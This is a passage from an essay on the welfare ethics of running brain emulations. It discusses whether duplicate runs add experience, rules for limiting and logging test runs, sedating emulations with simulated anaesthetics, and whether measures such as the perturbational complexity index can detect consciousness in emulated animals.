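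Going back to an earlier saved state doesn't undo what happened afterwards. *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation* begins with a man who is kidnapped, tortured and then restored to exactly his previous condition. The torture was still wrong, even though no trace of it remains. According to Live Science, Sandberg leaves open whether a human volunteer's emulation may agree to a very painful or lethal experiment if the team will delete the suffering copy and restore a backup. The backup will remember agreeing to the experiment but not the experiment itself, which doesn't help the copy that goes through it.

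### Running the same state twice

If a team starts a deterministic emulation twice from the same saved state with the same inputs, both runs will be identical. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or share one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification.

Bostrom defends Duplication partly by arguing that Unification has unacceptable consequences. Under Unification, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world, and torturing someone would be harmless if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed somewhere. In an infinite universe, chance would probably produce every possible human brain state, so nothing we did could cause new suffering. Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine ordinary evidence. In a universe that large, every possible wrong measurement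 occurs somewhere. We can trust our measurements because correct ones are far more common, but under Unification each distinct experience would exist only once, however many brains had it.

Bostrom argues that the view's unwelcome consequences help give the question its meaning, since without them it could look like a dispute about words. This is his answer to the possible objection that unwelcome consequences don't make a view false. The argument about evidence also doesn't depend on ethics.

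To find what separates one computer from two, he then imagines slicing lengthwise through every wire of a computer that is running a mind and inserting a thin insulator. Drawing an imaginary line down the wires changes nothing, and neither does moving the halves apart once they are insulated. So the second stream of experience must appear when the insulator goes in, because each half can then operate independently. Doubling individual components isn't enough if their signals merge again at once, since no single component does enough computing to support an experience.

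This affects engineering decisions such as how to catch hardware errors. Running an emulation on two separate machines and comparing them would double the amount of experience, while error correction inside a memory chip would not.

Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, is more sympathetic to the idea that repetition adds little. He imagines scanning Alice, who is 21 and terminally ill, and compares running the same good emulated life for her *N* times with running one life each for *N* different people. Kent sees little reason to care whether the lives run at the same time or one after another. But he feels that a billion identical Alices would be less valuable than a billion different people, a view he calls replication inferiority. The stronger view, replication futility, is that repeating Alice's life adds no value. Someone could hold this view and still accept that each run has its own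 experiences.

Kent says that if someone promised him an extra year of life, learning that the year would be replicated exactly would add little to his gratitude. This intuition seems weaker for suffering. It isn't obvious that a person facing ten seconds of torture should be equally unmoved on learning that it will happen a thousand times, even though no copy would remember the others.

Kent also argues that tiny differences shouldn't change the conclusion. If an exact repetition adds nothing, one in which a single pixel of the visual field is briefly the wrong shade should add almost nothing. But small changes in a neural network can grow until the activity in two runs is completely different, and he doesn't claim to know how similar two lives have to be. Thousands of fitting runs with slightly different parameters may therefore count as much more than one.

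Doubt about whether identical runs count separately makes little difference to the total. If a team gives Duplication 80% credence and Unification 20%, a thousand identical runs count as about 800 (0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 1), so the team should count every run.

Repeating an identical run teaches the team very little, because it is useful only for observing something the team failed to record before. Saving more data the first time is usually better. Running different tests from one saved state can be much more useful. Suppose each of 100 tests lasts 30 subjective seconds, but the model needs ten subjective minutes to settle first. Starting from scratch each time takes 1,050 subjective minutes, while settling once and branching takes 60. But if the emulation is in distress when the team saves it, all 100 tests will begin in distress, so the team should examine the saved state before branching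 from it.

### A procedure for test runs

Before each batch, the team should write down what it wants to find out and the shortest run that could answer it. Isbister's team calibrated its cortex model with runs of 6.5 seconds, and many questions about firing rates should need no more than that. If a run turns out to be too short, the team can extend it from its final saved state instead of starting again. Short runs are unsuitable for studying slow processes such as learning or sleep, where they may reveal nothing and so risk suffering for no benefit. They are also unsuitable if the activity at the start of a run is unusual, because many short runs would then consist mostly of that unusual activity.

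Automatic stop conditions can cut the delay in stopping a run from 60 seconds with a human operator to a second or less. The software might pause a run when firing rates leave a normal range, when neurons across the brain begin to fire together, or when pathways for pain or fear stay active for longer than the test requires. It should check for these conditions at fixed intervals of subjective time, because at five times real time, one check per clock second would leave five subjective seconds between checks. It should also stop every run at a maximum length, regardless of the activity.

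A damaged emulation might suffer without showing any of these signs, and the maximum length is the only condition that doesn't depend on recognising suffering. False alarms also add to exposure if the team restarts the stopped runs from the beginning. If the software wrongly stops a fifth of all attempts, halfway through on average, total exposure rises by about an eighth. The team can avoid this by having someone check the saved state and then resuming from it, but a team that gets too many false alarms may loosen the stopping conditions.

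The team should also keep a log of exposure. For each run, it would record the model version, the starting state, the number of copies, the run's length in subjective and clock time, the reason for stopping, and whether the run exactly repeated an earlier one. A reviewer who thinks clock time matters, or who discounts duplicates, could then calculate a different total from the same log. The software that schedules the runs should write the log, because researchers may forget small runs or leave out embarrassing ones.

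Even a complete log records only time, so an hour of agony looks the same in it as an hour of dreamless sleep. Someone could also bypass the scheduler and keep runs out of the log, though an auditor could catch large omissions by comparing the log with the machine's total computing time. Bostrom and Shulman imagine a more thorough check for the distant future, in which a digital inspector examines everything on a private computer, reports any crime, and then erases its memory of the rest.

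A limit on the number of copies should account for their speed. If the team decides that no more than ten subjective minutes may pass, across all copies, during a 60-second delay, then the number of copies multiplied by their speed relative to real time must not exceed ten. That allows 1,200 copies at 1/120 of real time, but only two at five times real time. This limit doesn't restrict successive runs, since a team could replace its two copies every few minutes all year. The team therefore also needs a limit on total subjective time, and someone outside the team should have to approve any increase. Neither limit will stop a person who obtains the saved state from running it elsewhere.

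## Running an emulation asleep or sedated

Short runs limit how long an emulation can suffer, but they don't change what it experiences during them. A team might be able to prevent most experience by keeping the emulation in a state like deep sleep or general anaesthesia and waking it only for tests that require it.

*The Interests of Digital Minds* describes the British rule that researchers who work on living animals must refine their methods to reduce suffering, for instance by using anaesthetics. Live Science reports Sandberg's suggestion of giving emulations virtual painkillers or leaving out the systems for pain. Unconsciousness would prevent fear and confusion as well as pain, which matters when nobody knows what kind of distress a faulty model might feel.

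When an emulation is asleep rather than paused, the computer still calculates what every neuron does, so the team can learn from the run, and the run still counts towards exposure. The team hopes that this activity involves little or no experience.

### How a model falls asleep

In an awake brain, cortical neurons fire irregularly and mostly out of step. In deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, they alternate between firing together and falling silent together. Electrodes on the scalp record this as large, slow waves, fewer than four a second.

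A modeller can imitate sleep by weakening the signals that keep the cortex awake. Levels of acetylcholine, one of these signals, fall during deep sleep, and neurons then slow down more quickly as they fire. The modeller can imitate propofol, a common anaesthetic, by making inhibitory signals last longer.

Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025), in *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, did both. They started with a network of 10,000 neurons, a fifth of them inhibitory. Each spike from an inhibitory neuron adds a conductance to the neurons that receive it, which then fades:

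*g(t) = Q · e^(−t/τ)*

Here *Q* is the size of the signal and *τ* sets how long it lasts. The total inhibition from one spike is *Q* × *τ*, so lengthening *τ* from 5 to 7 milliseconds, as the team did for propofol, makes each spike 40% more inhibitory. Another setting, *b*, controls tiring. Each time an excitatory neuron fires, the model adds *b* to a current that holds the neuron back and takes about half a second to fade.

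With the waking settings, the network has two stable states, silence and self-sustaining activity. If inhibition lasts long enough or *b* is large enough, only silence is stable. Slow waves arise near this boundary. While the neurons fire, the tiring current builds up until activity can no longer sustain itself. The network then falls silent, the current fades, and firing can start again. The longer inhibition lasts, the smaller the *b* needed to produce this cycle.

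For their whole-brain model, Sacha and colleagues connected 68 regions of the human cortex according to brain scans. They represented each region by its average firing rates instead of by separate neurons, so this is a simulation and not an emulation. They used these settings:

| Simulated state | Tiring per spike (*b*) | Inhibition lasts (*τ*) | Excitation lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 5 picoamps | 5 ms | 5 ms |
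| Deep sleep | 120 picoamps | 5 ms | 5 ms |
| Propofol | 30 picoamps | 7 ms | 5 ms |
| Ketamine | 30 picoamps | 5 ms | 3.75 ms |

All three unconscious settings produced slow waves. The team then stimulated one frontal region for 50 milliseconds, in 60 runs per state. With the waking settings, the response spread widely and reached some regions late. With the unconscious settings, only a few regions responded, mostly soon after the pulse, and the perturbational complexity index was lower, as it is in people who are asleep or under anaesthesia.

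The team also compared the model with brain scans of 26 people awake and under propofol. Under the drug, people's brain activity followed the anatomical connections more closely. The same change appeared in the model, but it was larger. This is fairly good evidence that changing a few settings can put a model into something like an anaesthetised state. Emulation researchers would do better to imitate propofol or sleep than ketamine, because ketamine causes vivid hallucinations at lower doses.

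That model covers only the cortex. In *Thalamocortical control of propofol phase-amplitude coupling*, Soplata, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) simulated propofol in a model thalamus of 100 cells, which was silent without the drug. For a low dose they doubled the strength and duration of inhibition, and for a high dose they tripled both. At either dose the thalamus began to fire steadily 8 to 12 times a second, a rhythm that also appears in patients under propofol. The extra inhibition lowers the cells' voltage enough to prime a current that makes them fire in bursts afterwards.

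A later model by some of the same researchers joins the thalamus to the cortex and includes signals from the brainstem. In *Rapid thalamocortical network switching mediated by cortical synchronization underlies propofol-induced EEG signatures*, Soplata, Adam and colleagues (2022) found that this network switches every few seconds between a continuous rhythm in the thalamus and a pattern in which the thalamus and cortex repeatedly fall silent together. The continuous rhythm dominates at doses that only just cause unconsciousness, and the shared silences take up more of the time as the dose rises. A team that wants a wide margin of safety should therefore aim for a state with frequent shared silences, well beyond the point where a patient would stop responding.

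Running an emulation asleep or sedated only works if the model has a waking state. The fly model by Shiu and colleagues, for example, is silent until stimulated, so sedating it at rest would achieve nothing.

### What a team can test in this state

Resting rhythms are the easiest to check. The team compares the emulation's slow waves with recordings from the same species asleep or under the same drug, including how long the silences last and how the waves travel across the cortex. But a good match is weak evidence that the emulation is accurate, because Sacha's team got slow waves from three different sets of changes. A model with the wrong wiring could probably produce slow waves too.

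The team can learn more from evoked responses, by flashing a light at a simulated eye or replaying the flick of a whisker and checking whether the right neurons respond at the right time. Neuroscientists have done many such experiments on anaesthetised animals, so the team can compare the emulation's responses with real data. But these tests mostly cover the early sensory pathways. If activity hardly spreads beyond a few regions, a mistake in the long-range connections may have no visible effect until the emulation wakes up.

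Sedated runs can also show whether activity stays within normal limits or builds up into a seizure. A model that fails this test needs repair before anyone wakes it, but passing is weaker evidence of how it will behave awake. *Cortical connectivity, local dynamics and stability correlates of global conscious states* reports that people under xenon, another anaesthetic, mostly had fewer patterns of brain activity that tended to grow rather than die away. Anaesthesia therefore seems to stabilise the cortex, and it might also stabilise a faulty emulation.

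Some reflexes survive light anaesthesia. Patients who haven't received a muscle relaxant often jerk a limb or grimace during surgery, according to *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*. Anaesthetists read these movements as signs that the anaesthesia is too light, and deepen it to stop them. A team that lightened an emulation's sedation to study a withdrawal reflex would give up part of its safety margin. It could instead test the reflex in an emulated spinal cord with no brain attached.

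An emulation must be awake to learn a new task, choose between options, find food or show almost any other behaviour. Some of the most demanding tests of the copy's quality depend on these behaviours, so researchers can use sedation to delay waking runs and do fewer of them, but not to replace them entirely.

### Waking in short windows

Once the emulation has passed its sedated tests, the team can save its state and wake it for a few subjective seconds by restoring the waking settings. The team then pauses the run and examines the recording. If nothing looks wrong, the team restarts from the saved sleeping state and lets the emulation stay awake longer. Because each run ends with a pause, the team doesn't have to put the emulation back to sleep, which spares it anything it might feel while going under.

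Two seconds seems a reasonable minimum for the first window. In a model like the one by Sacha and colleagues, the tiring current left over from sleep takes about 1.5 seconds to fall to 5% of its starting value, so a half-second window would mostly show an emulation that is still waking up. A model with slower chemical signals would need a longer window.

Suppose the team does ten runs each of two, ten and 60 seconds. If all goes well, the emulation is awake for 12 minutes, compared with ten minutes if the team had gone straight to the 60-second runs. If the two-second runs reveal a fault, it has been awake for only 20 seconds. If we count only faults that would show in the first two seconds, starting with shorter runs reduces waking time on average when the chance of such a fault is above about 17%. For early models, the chance is probably well above that. But the comparison assumes that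 a person finds the fault after the batch has finished. If an automatic stop condition would have caught it during a run, starting with shorter runs saves much less waking time.

The team shouldn't assume that the emulation is awake exactly when its settings are meant to keep it awake. The xenon study found that the level of consciousness didn't always change with the concentration of the drug, and that brain activity fluctuated as people lost and regained consciousness. Parts of an emulation might also wake before others. It would be safer to count a window as starting when the slow waves first weaken anywhere in the brain.

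### Conscious patients under anaesthesia

Sleeping people often dream, and so do some people under anaesthesia. Researchers call this disconnected consciousness, because the person has experiences but isn't aware of their surroundings. In connected consciousness, the person is also aware of their surroundings, and anaesthetists have a way to detect this.

During many operations, patients receive a drug that paralyses their muscles, so they couldn't signal even if they were awake. In the isolated forearm technique, which Tunstall introduced in the 1970s, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm before giving this drug. The cuff keeps the drug out of the forearm, so the patient can still squeeze a hand when asked.

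*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) describes a study in which researchers asked 260 adults at six sites to squeeze a hand shortly after an anaesthetist had put a breathing tube into their windpipe. Twelve of them (4.6%) responded, and five of those squeezed again to report pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation. Earlier research had suggested that as many as 37% might respond after a painful stimulus.

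In 2023 another international study used the same technique on patients aged 18 to 40, because younger people had seemed more likely to respond. Of the 338 who completed it, 37 (11%) responded. The rate was 13% among women and 6% among men. The researchers also read out nonsense statements as a control. Thirteen patients responded to the command but not to the nonsense, while four did the opposite, so a few of the responses may not have been deliberate.

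Both studies tested patients just after a strong stimulus. Patients were less likely to respond if they were given inhaled anaesthetic (in the 2017 study) or a continuous supply of anaesthetic (in the 2023 study) before the tube went in, so a gap in the dose may explain some of the responses. That is mildly encouraging for emulations, because a simulated drug doesn't wear off unless someone changes the settings. But the technique detects only patients who can understand a command and act on it, so it misses anyone who is dreaming.

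A team also can't rely on an emulation to show that it is conscious. Patients in these studies don't move spontaneously to alert anyone, according to *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia*. Asking them afterwards doesn't help much either, because people rarely remember either kind of consciousness after the procedure, according to the review *General Anesthesia*. A human emulation that reported experiencing nothing might have forgotten what it experienced, and a team can't test a mouse emulation by asking it to squeeze a hand.

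Brain monitors don't reliably distinguish anaesthetised patients who respond to commands from those who don't. They convert a few electrical signals from the forehead into a number, usually from 0 (no activity) to 100 (wide awake). In the 2017 study, patients who responded averaged 52 after the breathing tube went in, and the others averaged 43. The standard deviation was 16 in both groups, so many patients who responded must have had lower readings than some who didn't. Gaskell, Hight and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Frontal alpha-delta EEG does not preclude volitional response during anaesthesia* that patients can respond to commands even when the front of the brain shows the slow waves and alpha rhythm of anaesthesia.

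### Sedating a model that doesn't work yet

Propofol usually works on human brains, but nobody knows whether a simulated version will work on an emulation that still has serious faults. For example, if the emulation's inhibitory neurons have the wrong connections, then by strengthening their effect, the drug might silence other inhibitory neurons and make the rest of the brain more active.

Adding a simulated anaesthetic doesn't always quieten a network, even in a model built by specialists. *A Potential Mechanism of Sodium Channel Mediating the General Anesthesia* describes a model of the thalamus and cortex in which propofol's simulated effect on sodium channels excited the network. Real propofol can also cause excitement at low doses, so the model may have reproduced a real effect.

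There is also no standard way to translate a dose into settings. Doubling both the strength and duration of inhibition, as in the thalamus model's low dose, makes each inhibitory signal about four times as large in total. Sacha's team increased it by only 40%, though they also made the neurons tire faster. The right settings depend on how excitable the rest of the model is, which is one of the things an early emulation is most likely to get wrong.

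Sedation is therefore least reliable in early runs, when the emulation has the most faults and sedation is most needed. Sandberg's principle of analogy is a reason to assume, as a precaution, that the emulation can suffer, but not that an anaesthetic that works on the animal also works on the emulation.

### Checking every neuron

A team doesn't have to trust the simulated drug, because it can check the drug's effect on the emulation's activity. Hospital monitors mostly record from the forehead because it has no hair, and *The quantitative EEG in electroencephalogram-based brain monitoring during general anesthesia* suggests that this placement might be why they miss some patients who can still respond. The software running an emulation can record every neuron. The team can then check whether all regions repeatedly fall silent, measure how long each silence lasts, and find any small group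 of cells that stays active throughout.

The team could then set the dose by its effect. The software would strengthen inhibition until the shared silences reach a chosen length and frequency, and would pause the run if none appear within a subjective second or two. A faulty emulation that resists the drug would then be active only for that time instead of an entire test.

This answers much of the objection, because an unexpected response to the drug would usually be visible, but it doesn't show that slow waves rule out experience. Neurons fire between the silent periods, and nobody knows whether a few hundred milliseconds of firing could support a brief experience. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* warns that no single measurement captures an anaesthetic state, and that deep anaesthesia can include unexpectedly complex activity.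 The evidence linking slow waves to unconsciousness comes from living brains, so it may not apply to a badly damaged copy.

Sedated runs therefore need some weight in the team's calculations. Let *p* be the expected harm of a sedated hour as a fraction of that of a waking hour. Sedated testing reduces the total when

*p × sedated hours < waking hours saved*

Replacing 200 waking hours with 600 sedated hours lowers the expected harm only if *p* is below a third. The forearm studies don't measure *p*, since they count patients who respond to a command, not hours of experience. A value well below a third still seems plausible for an accurate emulation with slow waves in every region. But if the simulated drug hardly affects the emulation, *p* could be close to 1, and the plan would nearly triple the expected harm of this part of the testing.

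A team can improve its odds by first testing the simulated drug on an emulated slice of cortex, where the risk of suffering is probably much lower. Laboratories can apply the real drug to a living slice at several doses and measure how inhibition changes. Inhibition in the emulated slice should change in the same way. If it doesn't, the team has found a fault in its simulated synapses before using them to build a whole brain.

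## Using animal emulations to develop tests for consciousness

Slow waves are only indirect evidence that a sedated emulation feels nothing. A team would rather have a test for consciousness itself before anyone runs a human emulation. One plan is to develop the test on emulations of animals whose suffering would probably matter less, starting with flies and moving on to mice.

In *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) argue for new tests that could also apply to brain-injured patients, animals and AI. In *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, Koch (2026) summarises their strategy as starting with cases on which everyone agrees, moving to similar cases and then to stranger ones, and adjusting trust in each test according to how well the tests agree.

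Starting with flies doesn't fit this strategy well. To check a test, a team needs cases where it already knows the answer. Nearly everyone accepts that an awake mouse is conscious and that a deeply anaesthetised one probably isn't. Nobody knows whether a fly is ever conscious, so a high score in an awake fly might mean that the fly feels something or that the test doesn't work. The team can use flies to get the software and statistics working, but it has to use mice to set the test's threshold, and their suffering probably matters more.

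### What an emulation allows that an animal does not

Researchers can record every neuron in an emulated mouse at every time step, compared with about 1% in a living one. They can also repeat a moment exactly from a saved state, whereas a living animal has changed by the second trial and may remember the first. Finally, they can change one thing at a time. Collins mentions switching populations of neurons, single neurons or even parts of a neuron on and off.

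Emulations could help to test an idea from Jonathan Birch, who helped to develop the eight criteria for pain. He has suggested that conscious perception might make several abilities available together, such as linking two events separated by a gap in time and quickly reversing a learned association. If so, these abilities should appear or disappear together as a stimulus gets stronger or weaker. In a living bee, each trial teaches the bee something and affects the next. With an emulated bee, a team could test each ability from the same saved state, then disable one pathway at a time and see whether the abilities fail together. If they did, they would probably share a mechanism, which would be a good candidate for a marker of consciousness. The test would need an emulation that can learn, which the current fly model can't.

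### How the perturbational complexity index works

The best-validated measure in people is the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Casali and colleagues (2013) introduced in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. They reasoned that a conscious brain's areas affect one another but don't all do the same thing. They measure both properties at once in four steps:

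1. **Pulse.** A magnetic coil against the head briefly excites a patch of cortex. The researchers repeat this many times (150 in their illustrated example) and average the responses.
2. **Record.** About 60 scalp electrodes pick up the response over the next 300 milliseconds. Software estimates where in the cortex it came from and fills in a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment. An entry is 1 if the pulse caused significant activity there and 0 if it didn't.
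3. **Compress.** An algorithm called Lempel–Ziv, related to those that shrink computer files, counts how many distinct patterns it needs to rebuild the table.
4. **Normalise.** The researchers divide this count by roughly what a random table of the same size, with the same share of ones, would give.

In symbols,

*PCI = c · log₂(L) / (L · H)*, with *H = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)*

Here *c* is the number of distinct patterns, *L* is the number of entries in the table, and *p* is the fraction of entries that are 1. A large random table scores about 1, and a very repetitive table scores close to 0.

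A brain can get a low PCI score because its response stays near the coil, or because the response spreads across the cortex but looks much the same everywhere. Casali and colleagues saw both in one sleeper. A weaker pulse caused a brief local response and a stronger one set off a slow wave across the cortex, but PCI was between 0.2 and 0.25 both times, compared with 0.51 when the same person was awake.

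| State | PCI |
|---|---|
| Awake, 32 healthy people | 0.44–0.67 |
| Lightly sedated with propofol | 0.34–0.42 |
| Non-REM sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Deep sedation or anaesthesia (midazolam, propofol or xenon) | 0.12–0.31 |
| Locked-in patients, who are aware but almost completely paralysed | 0.51–0.62 |
| Patients in a vegetative state | 0.19–0.31 |

Another sleeper scored 0.46 during REM sleep and reported a dream on waking. This result is encouraging because asking patients to squeeze a hand can't detect dreaming.

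*Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016) set the index's threshold at 0.31. This threshold perfectly separated conscious from unconscious states in people who could say what they had experienced, including people who were dreaming or under ketamine. The researchers chose the threshold to fit this group, so their results with other patients are better evidence. The index detected 94.7% of minimally conscious patients, who show only slight and inconsistent signs of awareness. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) used the same threshold in Moscow and detected 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients.

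Results from patients who show no signs of awareness are harder to interpret. Nine of 43 such patients scored above the threshold in the 2016 study, as did four of 11 in Moscow. They may be conscious but unable to show it, or their scores may be false positives. Sinitsyn and colleagues had six-month outcomes for three of their four. One had become minimally conscious and two had not improved.

Researchers have adapted the method to animals by stimulating the brain directly with an electrode. In 2021 Alessandro Arena and colleagues reported that rats' responses were complex when the rats were awake and much simpler under propofol or sevoflurane. In 2018 Mattia D'Andola and colleagues tried a version on slices of ferret cortex and found that the responses became more complex when they added chemicals that imitate the signals of waking. Few people would conclude that the slices had become conscious,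 so the method may only detect a state that accompanies consciousness when the rest of the brain is present.

### Computing the index in an emulation

Delivering the pulse is easy in an emulation because the software can inject current into any neurons the team chooses. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (Ziemann, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes several problems with delivering it magnetically. The coil excites the surface of the brain more than deeper structures, it can make scalp muscles twitch, and researchers typically have to average more than 100 responses to get a clear signal. A simulated pulse avoids the first two problems.

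To measure an emulation's perturbational complexity index (PCI), the team should still average over many trials, starting from different moments and counting only the effects that recur. If the team instead ran the emulation just twice from the same saved state, with and without the pulse, it could attribute every difference to the pulse. But one extra spike can eventually change the firing of neurons all over a network, and those scattered differences would look almost random. Random patterns score highly, so a network that merely amplifies small disturbances could get a high PCI. With 150 starting states, and 300 milliseconds with and without the pulse from each, the recommended method takes 90 seconds of subjective time.

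The human threshold won't carry over to the emulation, because a table with a row for every neuron will give a different score from one with a row for each patch of cortex. The team should therefore calculate the signals that electrodes would pick up in the emulated brain, with the simulated electrodes in the same places as real ones in living mice, and set the threshold using recordings from awake and anaesthetised mice.

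A team also has to decide in advance where to send the pulse. Sinitsyn and colleagues tested at most three places in each patient and used the highest score, because a damaged area may respond poorly. A team can try thousands of places in an emulation, but the highest of that many scores will sometimes pass the threshold by chance.

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) may suit faulty emulations better than a simple comparison with a healthy animal's activity. If neurons all over the brain fire together, as in some seizures, the response to stimulation will probably be repetitive and score low. An emulation that is abnormal in some other way but still gives a complex response should worry the team more. However, the index doesn't distinguish pleasure from pain, and nobody has validated it on software. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) applies a similar measure to artificial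 agents, but uses it to challenge theories rather than confirm consciousness, and acknowledges that the score may move opposite to the direction a theory predicts.

### Behavioural markers and lists of indicators

Researchers could also test an emulation against the eight criteria that Gibbons and colleagues used for insects. It would meet the three anatomical criteria automatically, because the team copied the anatomy. Testing the other five, such as weighing harm against food or seeking out a painkiller, requires a simulated body and in some cases a model that can learn. As with tests of accuracy, the team has to avoid using data on these behaviours to fit the model.

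A marker of consciousness that works in one kind of system may not work in another. The Transmitter's *babies bees and bots on the hunt for markers of consciousness* discusses the "global effect", a neural response that some researchers treat as a marker in adults. Its author has used the effect to argue that young infants are conscious, but accepts that the marker might not work in infants and thinks finding it in an AI system would be little or no evidence of consciousness.

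Another approach is to look for internal features that are important in theories of consciousness, because a system can imitate behaviour without having those features. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) listed 14 indicators, such as feedback within sensory processing and a global workspace. They concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with all the indicators.

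Butlin, Long and others presented the method more formally in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025). Each indicator raises or lowers the probability that a system is conscious, and an assessor considers them together. The method's working assumption is still computational functionalism, the view that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, though the 2025 paper argues that the method could accommodate other theories. Eight of the paper's 20 authors published a follow-up on mimicry, *Consciousness indicators, mimicry, and internal variants* (2026).

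Other researchers have extended the lists. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), Shiller, Duffy and colleagues use 206 indicators. They ask experts how likely a system is to have each one, calculate the probability that it is conscious under each of several theoretical views, and average the results, weighted by the credence given to each view. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) also covers theories on which physical material matters to whether a system is conscious. It mentions Campero's 2024 catalogue of indicators for experiences that feel good or bad, which is closer to what a welfare reviewer needs than a test for consciousness in general.

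An accurate mouse emulation will have the same functional indicators of consciousness as a mouse, so a list of these indicators is most useful for assessing incomplete or faulty emulations. For example, a reviewer could check whether feedback between sensory areas works and whether any signal reaches the whole cortex.

### Why an accurate copy passes every test

All these tests measure function: how neurons respond to a pulse, what an animal does when injured, or how information moves through the brain. An accurate emulation reproduces function, so if the mouse passes, the emulated mouse will pass too, whether or not it feels anything. A pass can show that the emulation is accurate. But someone who believes software can feel and someone who thinks it can't would both expect the emulation to pass before it is run, so the result gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

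Koch sets out the arithmetic with Bayes' rule:

*odds after the test = odds before × (chance of passing if conscious ÷ chance of passing if not)*

To apply it here, we have to separate two questions: whether software of this kind can feel, and whether this copy matches its original. For the first, we use a probability of 25% as an example. *AI and Consciousness* reports that the philosopher David Chalmers gave about this figure in 2023 for the chance of conscious AI within a decade, which is a different question. We also assume that the copy has a 40% chance of matching the mouse, and that a matching copy passes the test 90% of the time and a non-matching one 10% of the time, whether or not software can feel.

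The overall chance of a pass is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. After a pass, the probability that the copy matches is 0.36 ÷ 0.42, or 86%. The probability that software can feel stays at 25%, because a pass is equally likely whether or not software can feel, which makes the ratio in Koch's formula 1.

| | Before the test | After a pass | After a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software of this kind can feel | 25% | 25% | 25% |
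| This copy matches the mouse | 40% | 86% | 7% |
| This copy feels, if only matching copies can | 10% | 21% | 2% |
| This copy feels, if bad copies are half as likely to | 18% | 23% | 13% |

So a pass can raise the probability that this copy feels, but never above the 25% we started with. The last row is more worrying because, if faulty copies can feel, failing the test is only slightly reassuring, and most of the copies a team makes will fail.

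Koch distinguishes two gaps in the evidence, calibration and transfer. We can check a weather forecaster's calibration by seeing whether it rained on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, but we can't check an indicator of consciousness this way in artificial systems, because we don't already know whether any of them are conscious. The problem of transfer would remain even if an indicator worked perfectly in every living animal. Applying it to software would require assuming that the link between the indicator and experience still holds there, and evidence from animals can't support that assumption by itself. Koch doesn't claim that software can't be conscious, or that the difference in material is enough to decide the question.

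A team could examine the hardware instead of measuring function. Under integrated information theory, for instance, an emulated mouse on an ordinary computer could fail a test that the mouse passes. But an expert could work out that result from the theory and the chip's design without running the emulation, and the result would be only as convincing as the theory.

Research on people runs into the same problem. Suppose consciousness depends on some property of living neurons that an emulation leaves out. To discover this, researchers would have to remove the property from someone's brain and ask the person what had changed. If the neurons kept firing as before, the person would give the same answers, so the answers couldn't reveal whether the property mattered to consciousness. If the firing changed, an accurate emulation would have had to reproduce the property's effects on firing anyway.

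I think the objection defeats any claim to have proved that software feels, but it does less damage to the practical case for these tests. Under the rule of assuming the most, a team should already act as though its emulated mouse can feel. The team still needs to know which versions and states of the emulation are most likely to involve experience, and functional tests provide some evidence about that. For example, they could help the team choose between two ways of sedating the mouse, even if the team never finds out whether the mouse feels anything when awake.

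### Attempts to get round the objection

In her 2019 book *Artificial You*, the philosopher Susan Schneider proposed a chip test. Surgeons would replace part of a volunteer's brain, in an area that supports conscious experience, with a microchip that does the same job. The volunteer would then say whether anything was missing. If part of their experience disappeared, engineers would try another chip. Repeated failure would suggest that chips of that kind can't support consciousness, and success would suggest that they can.

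David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel criticised the proposal in 2021. If the chip sends exactly the same signals to the rest of the brain as the tissue did, the volunteer will say that nothing has changed, even if something has. If the signals differ, a report of loss might only mean that the chip is badly made. The test relies on the volunteer's introspection, but the objection gives a reason to doubt that introspection is accurate in this situation.

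A defender might reply that people would surely notice if their visual experience vanished. Chalmers relied on a similar intuition in a 1990s thought experiment where chips replace a person's neurons one at a time without changing the person's behaviour. If the person's experience faded, they would still sincerely insist that colours looked as bright as ever. Chalmers found it hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong, and concluded that the experience would probably remain. This is a serious argument for functionalism, but performing the surgery would add little to it, because the thought experiment already includes what the person would say.

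The chip test would also need a device that could take over a piece of cortex with all its connections while the volunteer was awake. Even a convincing success would show only that a living brain with a chip in it can feel, not that an emulation with no living tissue can. A mouse can't take the test, because it can't report what is missing.

Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed a different test for AI systems that haven't learned about consciousness from people. An examiner checks whether the system understands ideas such as leaving one's body, which might be hard to grasp for a system that has no experiences. A human emulation wouldn't qualify for the test, because it would have the memories of someone who had heard of these ideas.

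Koch suggests a more modest programme. Researchers would compare systems that differ in physical material, wiring or how their activity changes over time, such as living tissue, tissue joined to electronics, neuromorphic chips and connectome-based simulations. For example, a team could put slices of mouse cortex and emulations of them into sleep-like and waking-like states, and see whether PCI changes in the emulations as it does in the slices. If it didn't, the team would have a reason not to use PCI on emulations. If it did, PCI would have passed a necessary check, though Koch says this wouldn't show that it tracks consciousness in software.

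Researchers could learn more about software from failing to build an accurate emulation than from succeeding. If teams included every known feature of the mouse brain and their copies still failed in the same unexplained way, it would be more plausible that brains do something computers can't easily copy. Most functionalists and many of their opponents expect accurate copies to be possible eventually, so success should change their views much less.

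### Whether developing the test causes the suffering it is meant to detect

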